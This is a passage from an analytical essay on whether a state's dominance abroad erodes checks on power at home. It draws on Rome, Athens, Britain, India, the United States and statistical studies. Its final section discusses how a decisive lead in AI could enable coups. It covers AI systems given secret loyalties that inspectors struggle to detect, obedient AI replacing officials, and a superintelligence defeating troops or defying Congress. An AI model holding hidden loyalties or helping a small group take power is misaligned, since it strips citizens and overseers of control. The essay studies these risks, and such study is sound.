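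A few paragraphs in a survey can't reproduce years of living with a frightening enemy. In a 2024 study, Joshua Schwartz and Dominic Tierney found that a more vivid warning did reduce partisan hostility when readers also learned that leaders of both parties agreed about the danger. That condition is hard to meet, because leaders who are already fighting each other have little reason to say they agree. After the attacks of 2001, the United States had both a vivid threat and agreement among its leaders, yet by Myrick's measures partisan division reached record levels within two years.

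These experiments also did not test Sallust's claim that danger makes citizens watch their leaders more closely. Neither Myrick nor Yeung and Xu asked whether frightened people would punish a president who broke the law. The vote of 2001 suggests that fear might have the opposite effect, since Congress almost unanimously gave the president a war power with no end date.

### Whether rivalry harms democracy

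In *The Rivalry Peril* (2025), the historian Michael Brenes and the international relations scholar Van Jackson argue that competition with China is itself bad for American democracy. In their view, it encourages racism, makes dissent look disloyal and directs money to the military instead of reforms that would reduce inequality. They think people nostalgic for the Cold War forget its repression. Their argument is close to the garrison-state thesis, although they are more concerned with prejudice and economic inequality than with rule by soldiers.

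The Justice Department's China Initiative supports part of their case. It began in 2018 as a campaign against economic spying, but prosecutors also charged university scientists, many of Chinese descent, with failing to disclose links to China. Several of those cases collapsed, and the department ended the programme in 2022 after critics said it had created an appearance of bias.

Rivalry with China explains much less of what happened in 2025. Trump's tariffs covered close allies as well as China, and his order under the Alien Enemies Act named a Venezuelan gang. His lawyers defended the dismissal of agency heads with a theory about the president's constitutional powers that was unrelated to any foreign country. Lasswell's prediction about war scares fits better, because rulers can exaggerate dangers even when they have no serious rival.

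### The order of events

The dates do not fit the fear-of-enemy thesis well. V-Dem's score for the United States was higher in 2015, after 24 years without an equal rival, than it had been in 2006. The large falls came in 2017, as American officials were beginning to treat China as a rival, and in 2025, after both parties had accepted that view. A supporter of Sallust could reply that decay takes time, since 58 years passed between the fall of Carthage and Sulla's march on Rome. But if the thesis allows for a delay that long, almost any later decline could count as evidence for it. A more reasonable reply is that ordinary Americans do not yet fear China enough for the thesis to apply. China has never threatened to conquer American territory, and it has far fewer nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union had.

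The garrison-state thesis explains the events of 2001 well but those of 2025 badly. Its supporters could say that the later events depended on the earlier ones, because presidents got used to acting alone in the war on terror. Common Dreams' opinion article *Hope in a Time of Democratic Decline* makes this case, listing precedents from Bush, Obama and Biden. That habit may well have carried over, but many of the legal tools used in 2025 predated the war on terror. The tariffs relied on a 1977 law and the deportations on a 1798 law.

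Domestic causes explain more of the decline. The parties were moving apart before the Soviet Union collapsed, and Congress is a weak check on a president when his own party controls it and its members fear his voters. TPM's *Trump II Sends Democracy Worldwide Into a Tailspin* quotes the International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance, which also traces the decline to conflicts much older than Trump's second term.

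America's allies lost the same Soviet enemy in 1991, but none of them became dominant. Between 2015 and 2025, V-Dem's scores for Canada and France barely changed, while Britain's fell from 0.79 to 0.69 and Italy's from 0.79 to 0.64. The end of the Soviet threat can't explain such different results by itself, and the British and Italian scores fell without either country being dominant. But the American score fell by 0.28, much more than any of theirs.

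## What the cases share, and what larger samples show

Rome was the only one of the five republics to permanently lose its checks on power while still dominant, and the only one whose commanders could pay and reward an army without approval from home. This suggests that dominance endangers a republic when citizens or their representatives lose control of armed force and revenue. Most of the cases fit that rule fairly well, but India doesn't, and five republics are too few to prove it.

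| Case | How dominant, and when | What happened to checks | How dominance could have caused it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athens, 478–403 BC | In the Aegean and only at sea, from about 466 | Assembly and courts gained power; oligarchs took over in 411 and 404 | Tribute paid for the fleet, and the fleet needed poor citizens | An assembly older than the empire; defeat by Sparta and Persian money |
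| Rome, 146–27 BC | Decisive from 168 | Voters gained the secret ballot but lost control of generals; one-man rule by 27 | Plunder and distant commands gave generals their own armies | Shortage of land; no state pensions for soldiers |
| Britain, 1815–1885 | Decisive at sea only | Commons kept control of taxes and the army; most men had the vote by 1885 | Peace removed the case for the war tax | Geography; fear of revolution; a reform movement older than the war |
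| India, 1971–1977 | In South Asia only, with China still a threat | Government jailed opponents and postponed an election; voters removed it in 1977 | Wartime powers outlasted the war | A court ruling against the prime minister; economic crisis |
| United States, 1945–1991 | No rival could defeat it until 1949; a strong rival afterwards | Black Southerners gained the vote; presidents gained control over war, and Congress recovered some of it | Secrecy about the bomb, and one person's control of it | Soviet rivalry; Vietnam; Watergate |
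| United States since 1991 | Sole superpower, with China a serious competitor from the 2010s | Presidents gained power after 2001; ratings fell sharply in 2025; the Supreme Court ruled against the president's tariffs in 2026 | Volunteers and borrowing made distant wars cheap for most voters | Terrorism; party conflict that began before 1991 |

### Money, soldiers and emergency powers

Foreign money did the most damage at Rome, where generals collected it in the field and spent it on their own legions. Athens also drew most of its revenue from abroad, yet its citizens gained power over officials in the same decades. Unlike at Rome, the citizens controlled the money. They voted in the assembly on how to spend it, and ordinary jurors could punish anyone who stole it. British ministers had no comparable income, so they had to shrink the state in 1816 when the Commons refused them a tax. American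 presidents and their staff have occasionally raised money without a vote in Congress, as in the arms sales to Iran and the tariffs of 2025. Investigators exposed the arms sales and judges ruled against the tariffs, but only after the money had started to arrive.

The cases differ even more sharply in where soldiers' loyalties lay. Roman soldiers depended on their generals for land, while Wellington's and MacArthur's men depended on the state. In 411 BC, the Athenian crews at Samos stood to lose their own political rights, and they turned against the oligarchs.

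Emergency powers outlasted the danger in both India and the United States, while in Britain the suspension of habeas corpus ended within a year. An expiry date helps, but how much depends on who can renew the power. British ministers had to persuade Parliament, while American presidents only have to sign a notice. Dominance explains little of this, because India kept its emergency powers for years after a defeat as well as after a victory.

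Quarrels at home tended to follow victory, as Sallust expected. They broke out within a year in Britain and within 13 years at Rome, and American parties fought more bitterly in the 1990s. Athenians, however, were most divided when a Spartan army was camped on their land. The effect on checks on power was much less regular. In Britain, the quarrels led to both the killings at Peterloo and the Reform Act.

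### Why India fits worst

In June 1975 Indira Gandhi needed only ordinary police to jail her leading opponents in one night. She had neither foreign plunder nor a private army. India's soldiers stayed in their barracks, and Parliament still voted the taxes.

She could do this because her party had a large majority in Parliament. Legislators who control money and the army can restrain a leader only if they are willing to refuse her, and hers weren't. Congress had a milder version of the same problem in 2025.

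This exception matters because modern democracies more often fail in India's way than in Rome's. In *Is democracy in danger?*, Treisman (2021) sorted past failures of democracy by how they happened, using three sets of ratings. In the two that go back to the nineteenth century, coups account for 44 and 51 per cent of failures, and elected leaders who dismantled democracy from office account for 49 and 39 per cent. In Freedom House's ratings, which start in 1972, coups account for 23 per cent and elected leaders for 76 per cent. Treisman thinks the elected leaders' share grew because coups became rare, and he doubts that elected leaders dismantle democracy more often than they used to.

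Foreign invasion and civil war together caused at most about a tenth of the failures. Decisive dominance removes the danger of invasion by definition, and it would have saved Denmark and Norway in 1940. But it does not protect a republic from its own officers and elected leaders, who caused nearly all the other failures.

So the rule about force and revenue explains military takeovers much better than elected leaders' use of the law against their opponents. Losing control of either force or revenue probably puts a republic in serious trouble, but keeping control of both doesn't protect it from a government that its legislature refuses to oppose.

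### Why a few famous cases prove little

People have studied the Roman republic for two thousand years largely because it fell. If writers mostly pick republics that collapsed, anything those republics had in common will look like a cause of collapse, even if republics that survived had it too. Treisman similarly complains that newspaper articles comparing present-day democracies with Weimar Germany or with Chile before its 1973 coup rely on a few selected cases.

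Britain and India help to correct this, but neither they nor Athens nor Cold War America dominated their rivals as fully as Rome did. Of the cases here, only Rome after 168 BC and the United States for perhaps two decades after 1991 came close to decisive dominance in most kinds of power. Rome remained a republic in that position for well over a century before becoming a monarchy, and the United States still holds elections.

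Long periods also contain many possible causes. In the 119 years between the destruction of Carthage and the settlement of 27 BC, Rome fought a war against its Italian allies and gave them citizenship, put down three large slave revolts, and may have had a serious shortage of farmland. All of these came before the republic fell, so a historian going by timing alone could blame any of them.

A simple calculation shows how weak the evidence from one republic is. Suppose that every republic has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down each year, whatever its external position. Its chance of surviving any one year is 0.99. Its chance of surviving 119 years is 0.99 multiplied by itself 119 times:

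$$0.99^{119} \approx 0.30$$

Such a republic has about a 70 per cent chance of falling between 146 and 27 BC, so the Roman Republic's fall would be unsurprising even if losing Carthage as a rival had made no difference.

If dominance instead doubles the yearly risk to 2 per cent, the chance of falling within 119 years rises from about 70 per cent to about 91 per cent. These chances are close enough that one fallen republic hardly helps to show which yearly risk is right. Someone who first thought both risks equally likely should now be only about 57 per cent confident in the higher one.

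The timing weakens even that small shift. At a risk of 2 per cent a year, half of all republics would be gone within 35 years, and at 1 per cent, within 69. Rome's republic lasted 119 years after Carthage fell, which if anything favours the lower risk. If it instead ended when Sulla marched on the city in 88 BC, after 58 years, the timing barely favours either.

The actual risk of breakdown varies by country and year. Treisman finds that economic development and long experience of democracy are associated with democratic survival. In 2021 he estimated that the risk of breakdown in the United States was extremely low, far below that of any democracy that had failed. He concedes that such estimates hold only while past patterns continue, and US democracy ratings have fallen a long way since then.

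### What larger samples show about threat

With hundreds of country-years instead of five republics, researchers can at least test whether danger and weak checks tend to go together. Many of the tests come from Gibler and his colleagues, who study threats to a state's home territory. Gibler wants to explain how much power becomes concentrated in a central government, and he says he has no theory of democratic stability. Power can become concentrated in this way in a democracy that survives.

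Earlier researchers usually asked whether a country had fought a war. Gibler thinks this misses a lot, because governments often centralise power when they merely expect one. He also counts territorial claims, past border conflicts and growth in neighbours' armies. Gibler (2012) explains in *Territorial threats and domestic institutions*, a chapter of his book, that a leader's extra power becomes permanent only after long exposure to danger, not after a single crisis.

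He contrasts Pakistan, where the army has backed most governments, with India, which he calls a rare exception because it stayed democratic despite the dispute over Kashmir. In line with this contrast, *External Territorial Threats and Military Regimes* reports that countries with territorial rivalries or claims were more likely to come under collegial military rule, in which officers govern as a group.

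Danger seems to make people less interested in checks on their leaders, contrary to Sallust's view that fear made citizens watch them more carefully. In *Individual-level expectations of executive authority under territorial threat*, Miller (2017) analyzed survey answers with a statistical model that allows for differences between countries. People whose countries faced territorial threats were more likely to want a leader free of legislative and other checks. Miller argues that defending territory requires quick decisions, so people start to see checks as obstacles to their own security.

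However, safety doesn't remove the wish for an unchecked leader. Miller's *American Values, Democracy, and the 'Strong Leader' Problem* (2016) describes a conference where another student objected to his including the United States, because it had no territorial disputes and a very long history of democracy. Miller responds that researchers who use the World Values Survey knew well before Donald Trump ran for president that some Americans wanted such a leader.

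*Democracy as a Security Asset* (Merkel, 2026) reviews about thirty years of research and grades the strength of the evidence on each question. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, which promotes democracy abroad, commissioned the review, and the British government paid for it, so some caution is warranted about its main message, that democracy makes countries safer. But the review also covers how danger affects democracies.

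Merkel rates the evidence as strong that people who feel insecure support strong leaders and limits on civil liberties more, but as only moderate that security threats expand executive power. When executive power does expand, it usually happens through lawful steps such as emergency decrees and counterterrorism laws. Public opinion doesn't always follow the pattern either. Some terrorist attacks produced only a brief rise in trust in government, and one study in Western Europe found that people could feel more threatened without wanting harsher policies for long.

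Merkel finds moderate evidence that civilian oversight of the armed forces matters more than military spending. Many stable democracies have large armies, and the risk comes when officers gain political influence or independence from civilian control. This fits the difference between Caesar's legions and the Cold War American army quite well.

**Control over war.** Peters and Wagner (2010), in *External Threat and Democratic Institutions*, studied whether governments need parliament's approval before sending troops on a mission. They covered 49 established democracies between 1989 and 2004, or 616 country-years. Parliament had this veto in 209 country-years and lacked it in 356. Peters and Wagner left out the other 51 because the rules were unclear or the data were missing.

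They measured threat by a country's defence spending as a share of national income, averaged over three years, and by its involvement in militarised disputes, in which states threaten or use force. Older disputes counted for less. In 1999, defence spending averaged 1.6 per cent of national income in countries with a parliamentary veto and 2.7 per cent in countries without one.

Peters and Wagner then adjusted for past military failures, the type of government and a British constitutional tradition, and reported results for 1989, 1994, 1999 and 2004. Each additional percentage point of defence spending multiplied the odds of having a veto by between 0.13 and 0.30, which would reduce an even chance to between 12 and 23 per cent. Involvement in disputes also predicted fewer vetoes in 1994 and 1999, but its effect in 1989 could easily have arisen by chance.

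These effects are large, but each calculation used only 27 to 41 countries. The study also provides little evidence about what happens when danger rises or falls, because 37 of the 49 countries had the same rule throughout. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia did abolish their vetoes, and case studies suggest they did so because they were joining NATO, which promised to defend them. They gave up a check on their governments while they were becoming safer, which doesn't fit the theory very well.

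Former British territories were less likely to have the veto. In Britain the decision to use force traditionally belonged to the Crown, and ministers later exercised that power on its behalf. Many countries copied the arrangement. Inherited constitutional habits, as well as danger, evidently matter here, as the domestic view predicts.

Peters and Wagner found no link between threat and a country's overall democracy score. But they included only countries that scored 9 or 10 on Polity, a widely used scale that runs from −10 to 10, so they couldn't see whether threat destroys democracies altogether.

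**Survival.** Karreth, Tir and Gibler (2022), in *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, studied failures among all democracies with contiguous neighbours from 1946 to 2016. Because the danger of a future attack can't be observed directly, they estimated it from several signs that earlier research had linked to territorial conflict, and allowed for uncertainty in the estimate. They found that democracies under high territorial threat failed at higher rates, even after accounting for other common causes of failure. They conclude that domestic causes alone can't explain why democracies fail.

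Older studies were less consistent, as Peters and Wagner recount. Mousseau and Shi compared countries before and after major wars and found that about as many became more democratic as became less so. Reiter studied the years from 1960 to 1992 and found no sign that staying out of conflicts helped democracies survive, although fighting an international war did make it harder for a dictatorship to become a democracy. Much of the disagreement may arise because Reiter measured actual conflicts, while Karreth and colleagues measured the danger of conflict. A country that arms heavily to prevent an attack would look peaceful in Reiter's data and threatened in theirs.

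Overall, the statistics favour the garrison-state thesis over the fear-of-enemy thesis: on average, danger weakens checks on leaders. Frightened people want fewer limits on their leaders, threatened countries are less likely to give parliament a veto over military missions, and democracies with dangerous neighbours fail more often. Athens and India show, however, that many other factors can decide a particular case.

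### A safe country and a dominant one

These studies compare threatened countries with safe ones, not dominant states with other states, and most safe countries have never had anything like Rome's power. Trinidad and Tobago, for example, has the lowest values on both measures of threat in Peters and Wagner's data, but it has no armies abroad or conquered wealth that a general could use against its parliament.

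The United States shows how easily a study can confuse threat with dominance. Peters and Wagner's measure of disputes averaged 3.3 across all countries. The American value was above 19.7 in every year and reached 27.8 in 2001, while the next highest country, Greece, reached 12.2. Peters and Wagner count this as a very high level of threat, so the lack of a firm congressional veto supports their theory. But the United States joins many distant disputes because it is strong enough to. A president who can intervene almost anywhere, at little risk to the country, might also resist asking Congress first.

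Even with the United States excluded, countries without a veto had more disputes in 1999, averaging 3.7 against 1.9 for countries with one. The general finding therefore doesn't depend on the United States, but it can't show whether danger or dominance explains the American case.

The way a country becomes safe may matter too. In *Rethinking Kantian Peace*, Tir and Gibler describe evidence that countries become less militarised and more democratic after they settle their borders peacefully, for example by transferring territory. In *Territorial Peace and Democratic Clustering*, Gibler and Tir argue that this is why democracies tend to cluster. These results are the closest thing to a test of what happens when a threat ends, and they are consistent with the hopeful half of the garrison-state thesis.

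After a border settlement, both neighbours can send soldiers home because each accepts the border. Victory also removes a threat, but the winner may still need soldiers to control the defeated country, and may have new territory to govern and new income to divide. Athens kept warships in service to collect tribute, and Rome kept legions in the provinces. A victor can also cut its army quickly, as Britain did after 1815 and the United States did after 1945, but unlike a country that has settled its borders, it can choose to keep its army to hold what it won.

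### Mass armies and the vote

Even a safe government may have to respect its citizens if it needs them to fight. The political scientists Ferejohn and Rosenbluth argue in *Forged Through Fire* that much of modern democracy came from this need. In a passage quoted in the Claremont Review of Books, they explain that governments desperate for soldiers may have to give more attention to ordinary people. According to their thesis, as reproduced in a 2017 Marginal Revolution blog post also titled *Forged Through Fire*, modern democratic republics came out of wars that required both manpower and money. Poor men could fight and rich men could pay taxes, so each group had something to bargain with.

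The theory implies that the rulers of a dominant republic have less reason to keep the bargain, because a country with no serious rival needs fewer soldiers. Ferejohn and Rosenbluth think democracy has broken down quickly when powerful elites no longer needed citizens to defend the state.

Some of the best evidence that states extend rights when they need people to fight comes from the timing of reforms. In 1918, after conscripting millions of men, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30. In 1971 the United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 while it was drafting young men to fight in Vietnam. A. Philip Randolph used the state's need for soldiers as leverage in 1948 when he threatened to organise Black men against the draft, and the Old Oligarch's argument about the rowers of Athens also links military service to political rights.

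The timing of other reforms does not fit the theory. Britain passed its nineteenth-century reform acts while it relied on volunteers and did not need a mass army. India gave every adult the vote in 1950 and has never had general conscription. Both countries had strong domestic reform movements, which could frighten or persuade rulers without a war.

Many governments have also raised huge armies without conceding political rights. Rosa Brooks, a law professor who reviewed the book for the Wall Street Journal, names Russia and China as exceptions to the trend so far. A government with enough police can conscript people who have no vote. Even in a democracy, soldiers' bargaining power can take effect slowly. The Vietnam War depended on the draft, yet an NYU Law article about the book mentions that American involvement continued despite widespread opposition among voters.

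Rome is probably the most awkward case. Its generals needed tens of thousands of citizens to fight, and those citizens bargained hard with their commanders and got land and money. An army of citizens protects a republic only if the soldiers want political rights and the state, not a general, has to satisfy them. Extreme danger can also weaken the soldiers' position, as it did at Athens in 411, when the assembly gave up its own powers.

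Technology affects how many soldiers a government wants. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* covers thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. In the nineteenth century, railways made very large armies practical by moving and supplying millions of men. Late in the twentieth century, precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful. The French Revolution made little difference to levels of mobilisation, although historians often treat it as the start of the mass army.

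This helps Ferejohn and Rosenbluth in one respect, because if railways explain why armies grew, democracy itself is less likely to have caused the growth. But the same decades brought factories, trade unions and widespread schooling, all of which could also have helped workers win the vote. The British and American electorates had started to widen before railways carried large armies anywhere.

The end of the mass army should be a better test, and so far it counts mildly against the theory. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960, the United States ended its draft in 1973, and France discharged its last conscripts in 2001. None took the vote away from poorer citizens afterwards. Athens kept its democracy for decades after it began to rely on hired rowers.

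Supporters of the theory can answer that institutions survive for a long time out of habit, as Finley argued about Athenian public pay. They can also point out that the war in Iraq required little of most American families. Brooks lists drones, private contractors, surveillance and cyberwarfare as ways for a rich state to fight without demanding much of its citizens. But all these governments still depended on ordinary people's work and taxes, so the end of conscription removed only part of citizens' bargaining power.

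## How a decisive lead in AI could change checks at home

Advanced AI could take away much of the bargaining power that citizens still have. Every dominant republic so far has needed large numbers of people to fight, work and pay taxes. AI that could do nearly all of the fighting and work might end that need, and the first country to have it might also come to dominate the world. Nobody has built such a system, so the arguments about it are forecasts, and only some of their steps can be tested against history.

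### Two routes to a decisive lead

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for "complete world domination". Even Rome never had that large a lead, since it never conquered the Parthians.

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner says he thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive militarily as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. Once superintelligence exists, he expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. In the Gulf War, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but its technology was 20 to 30 years behind. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks. Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

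Iraq had no nuclear weapons, though. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if military capability jumped too quickly for other states to build their own systems, and if the leader could stop a nuclear power from retaliating. Aschenbrenner expects that better sensors will find hidden submarines and that robot factories will build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. These defences would have to work almost perfectly, because one surviving submarine could destroy several cities.

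Just Security's *Is AI the Right Sword for Democracy?* disputes the more basic claim that AI wins wars between near-equals. An enemy can jam the communications that drones depend on, as Russia has done in Ukraine. The article covers military AI from the early 2020s, so it is weak evidence about superintelligence.

The second route is economic. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could pull far ahead without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions speculative. Today most economies grow roughly exponentially, so if two countries grow at the same rate, their relative size never changes. Davidson argues that AI able to do both mental and physical work would change this, because a country could turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output. Bigger economies would then grow faster. In his simplest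 model, with no trade and no copying, output follows this equation:

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

Here $Y_0$ is a country's starting output, $t$ is the number of years and $k$ is a constant. At any moment the growth rate equals $k$ times current output. Suppose one economy starts 50 per cent larger than another, and therefore initially grows at 3 per cent a year while the other grows at 2 per cent. After 30 years the larger economy is six times the size of the smaller one, and after 33 years about fifty times. A few months later the equation gives infinite output, which is impossible, so it can only describe a period before physical limits slow growth.

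A footnote to the Forethought essay gives a simpler version. At 3 per cent growth, an economy that is 50 per cent larger is about 14 years ahead, because $1.03^{14}$ is roughly 1.5. If both countries follow the same accelerating path 14 years apart, and output eventually doubles every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead. Its economy will then be $2^7$, or 128, times larger and will produce more than 99 per cent of the two countries' combined output.

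Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other three-quarters traded with one another, they would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs to start with more than half of world output. He thinks the United States might reach that share, since Britain's share once rose eightfold. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73 per cent of the total. But Britain's rise took from 1500 to 1900, by which time Germany and the United States had copied much of its industry. The United States and its allies already produce about half of world output, so as a bloc they would need a much smaller increase.

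Wealth alone would not let a country dominate the world. The American economy is many times the size of Russia's, yet Russia's nuclear weapons keep the United States from dictating to it. A very rich country would still have to turn its wealth into a defence against such weapons. Davidson also suggests that whoever held a temporary lead could make it permanent by seizing resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

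### Copying and intervention

Davidson takes very seriously the objection that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Copying is often much cheaper than scientific discovery, which is slow and expensive. China and Japan grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting others' methods. He adds that OpenAI's mere announcement of its o1 model in 2024 made similar systems easier to reproduce.

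The leader's own companies would help spread its technology abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could make a lot of money by, for example, showing German factories how to build better robots. German engineers could then take the robots apart to learn how they work. This would do much less to help other countries catch up if they had no comparable AI, because their human engineers would still be studying one generation of machines when the leader was already selling a much later one.

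To stop the copying, a government would have to forbid many profitable sales by its own companies. Davidson thinks that would conflict with many American values and take unusual coordination. He suggests it might happen if a bloc of democracies agreed to shut out authoritarian countries, or if a small group first staged a coup at home and then controlled the economy through obedient AI. In the second case, the loss of checks at home would come before world dominance and help to produce it, whereas at Rome dominance came first.

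Katzke and Futerman think gradual progress would be unlikely to produce a decisive advantage, because other states would see it coming and the technology would spread. They think fast progress might provoke a war, because rivals that couldn't steal the leader's work would have a reason to attack its data centres before the project was finished. If rivals could steal the work, the lead would disappear.

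According to Katzke and Futerman, a country racing to build superintelligence could avoid a serious risk of war in only three situations. First, its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. Second, it might hide its progress, but this is unlikely because data centres use so much electricity and employ so many people. Third, its rivals might believe they could win, but then the race would be very close and leave no time for safety. This argument assumes that governments calculate sensibly, but a sensible government might also decide that attacking a nuclear power was too dangerous.

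The threat of sabotage could also weaken checks at home. A country whose rivals were trying to stop it would be in great danger on its way to dominance, and the garrison-state thesis is that such danger weakens checks.

### The case for a democratic lead

Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence might let a dictatorship become permanent for the first time, because robot police could watch everyone and robot soldiers would never join a coup or a popular revolt. He thinks China could catch up by stealing American research and building power stations faster than the United States. He doesn't claim to know which values are right, but he prefers democracies because they can notice and correct their mistakes.

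He also wants a lead for safety reasons. A country with a two-year lead, unlike one with a two-month lead, could stop for six months to check that its systems were under control. He thinks a treaty with China is unrealistic because either side could gain so much by breaking it.

Aschenbrenner admits that anyone who held such power would find it hard not to use it against opponents. He hopes that Americans can rely on "the wisdom of the Framers", who wrote the constitution. But the Framers' checks depend on people who can refuse, as officials did in 2020 when they would not change the election results.

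Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, proposed in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority", as Katzke and Futerman quote him. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the time when democracies had no serious rival. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* calls the essay one of the most sophisticated accounts of what it would mean for AI to go well.

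One advantage of a coalition over a single dominant country is that its members might restrain each other. But Athens also led a coalition, and most of its allies could no longer resist it once they paid money instead of supplying ships. Democracies that rented all their AI from American companies could become similarly unable to resist the United States. The American record after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 isn't very reassuring either, since the country's democracy ratings held up for more than two decades and then fell steeply.

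Amodei later wrote more about the danger from democracies themselves in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026. He warned that because AI tools need very few people to operate them, they could get around the safeguards that keep a democracy's army and intelligence services from turning on its own citizens. He argued that democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic enemies, and he rejected domestic mass surveillance and propaganda.

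He gave a different reason for caution during Anthropic's dispute with the American defence department in 2026. In a statement quoted in Spill's *How to make sure AI doesn’t spy on us*, he wrote that autonomous weapons "cannot be relied upon to exercise the critical judgment" of professional troops. Better technology might solve that problem, but it would make the problem of too few operators worse, because a more reliable weapon needs less human supervision.

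### The same advantage at home

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the race for superintelligence and argue that they lead to a conclusion its supporters don't want.

1. Supporters of a race assume that the first country with superintelligence could defeat any other country's armed forces.
2. A few people would control the system. They might be the leaders of one company, the head of a government project or part of the national security establishment.
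3. Those people would have the same decisive advantage over the rest of their own country.
4. A coup would then be far more likely to succeed, and democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of whoever was in control.
5. A race makes this harder to prevent, because developers work quickly and in secret, without public input.

The argument depends on superintelligence giving a large military advantage. If the advantage is modest, a coup becomes harder, but there is also less reason to race. People who share Aschenbrenner's view of superintelligence's military power can't easily reject the third step.

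The atomic bomb is a partial counterexample to that step, because it gave the American government unmatched power to destroy foreign cities but no way to arrest senators or run the railways. Superintelligence would be more dangerous at home because the same systems could also do the work of police, officials and spies. At first, though, the rest of the country could stop the AI project more easily than a foreign rival could. A foreign army would have to cross an ocean to reach an American data centre, while the local police could walk in or cut off the electricity. The project's leaders would be safe from the police only once they also commanded enough physical force to keep officers out.

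Katzke and Futerman want superintelligence to follow moral or constitutional principles even when its operators order it not to, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. They doubt that anyone could settle such principles properly during a race.

They conclude that the United States and China are in a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer not to build superintelligence if it were confident the other wouldn't. They treat each country as a single actor that would regard the loss of its political system as a harm. The people making the decision might not regard that loss as a harm if they expected to be in control.

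### Whether republican limits can bind such power

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist, and Devanshu Singh took up this problem in a 2024 essay, *Bounding Power ~∞*. In the republican tradition that Deudney describes, people need protection both from foreign attack and from their own rulers, so a good constitution has to limit violence from both.

Katzke and Futerman cite the essay when they suggest that superintelligence may be incompatible with democratic institutions. Republics have survived by limiting power, and the two writers doubt that any limit could contain a power this great. If none could, the best remaining option might be "enlightened despotism", or rule by someone well-meaning who answers to nobody.

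*The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on constitutions for advanced AI, explains that constitutions work by penalizing abuses of power. It uses the example of Rome as Polybius described it, where the Senate could withhold supplies from a general's army. The Senate lost this leverage over Caesar once he could supply his own army. Dividing authority over AI among a president, a legislature and courts would therefore work only if each could withhold something the others needed.

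People outside a leading AI project could probably still check its power for some time. Even a superintelligence would need chips, electricity and factories, and outsiders would make most of these in the early years. Davidson's estimates give a rough idea of how long that dependence might last. To outgrow the rest of the world, a company with $1 trillion of machinery would have to double it every month for nine months, which would give it $512 trillion against about $400 trillion for everyone else. Davidson expected machinery to double about once a year soon after AI could do nearly all human work, so he would have bet against a company managing this. He later decided that much faster doubling was plausible.

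The danger might also come from a weaker government. *AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes two ways a free society can fail. Under a "despotic Leviathan", the state uses AI to watch and control people. Under an "absent Leviathan", the state loses legitimacy to private groups with more powerful AI. A company that had outgrown its country's economy would be an extreme example of the second, and voters have never been able to dismiss a company's directors.

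### How a small group could take power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and that this need spreads some power through society. It also describes three ways in which AI far more capable than the systems of 2025 could help one person or a small group seize power.

- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them.
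- Developers could give AI systems secret loyalties that later inspectors would struggle to find.
- A few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves, and so gain much better planning, persuasion and weapons research than anyone else.

AI could lead to a coup by two routes. If machines replace soldiers, someone who controls the machines could take power by force without persuading any human troops. AI could also help with older methods, by assisting an ordinary coup or an elected leader who is gradually removing limits on his power. Making AI obedient would not prevent either, since it might obey the wrong person.

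The second route resembles India's experience more than Rome's. Indira Gandhi's officials and police obeyed her in 1975, so replacing them with machines might have changed less than one might expect. It would have changed more in Athens in 411 BC, where rowers and hoplites helped bring down the oligarchs by refusing to obey them.

Forethought's researchers think countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them starts early. Michael Dickens is much more pessimistic, arguing in *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* that a de facto global dictatorship is likely whichever country builds superintelligence first. He imagines that DARPA, the American military's research agency, builds it first and the head of the project decides to take power. The superintelligence could defeat troops sent by the president to seize the data centres, and the agency could refuse an order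 from Congress to hand over control.

Dickens uses "default" to mean what happens unless people act to prevent it. His example also assumes that no other project is close behind and that the system will obey its director even when the orders are illegal. If there were several comparable projects, the president would have some superintelligence on his side too. Forethought's researchers agree that a single leading project makes a coup much more likely, but they still see a serious risk when there are several.

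A reader who replied to *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* on the forum LessWrong was not convinced that the dictatorship would be global, but agreed that AI which replaces human labour would probably destroy liberal democracy, suddenly or gradually. This claim is weaker because it requires no coup or world conquest, but the outcome is harder to guard against because citizens can lose their bargaining power without anyone breaking a law.

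### Rulers who no longer need citizens

Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews research on why rulers shared power. Like Ferejohn and Rosenbluth, he points to their need for soldiers and taxes, and he adds that industry came to need educated workers. He expects automation to reduce the need for soldiers and skilled workers. He also thinks AI could help dictators process information and protect them against coups, and that it could increase inequality and give an advantage to its least scrupulous users.

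His paper collects existing theories and adds no new test of them. Voting rights spread without conscription in nineteenth-century Britain and in India, so democracy might survive even if states need fewer soldiers.

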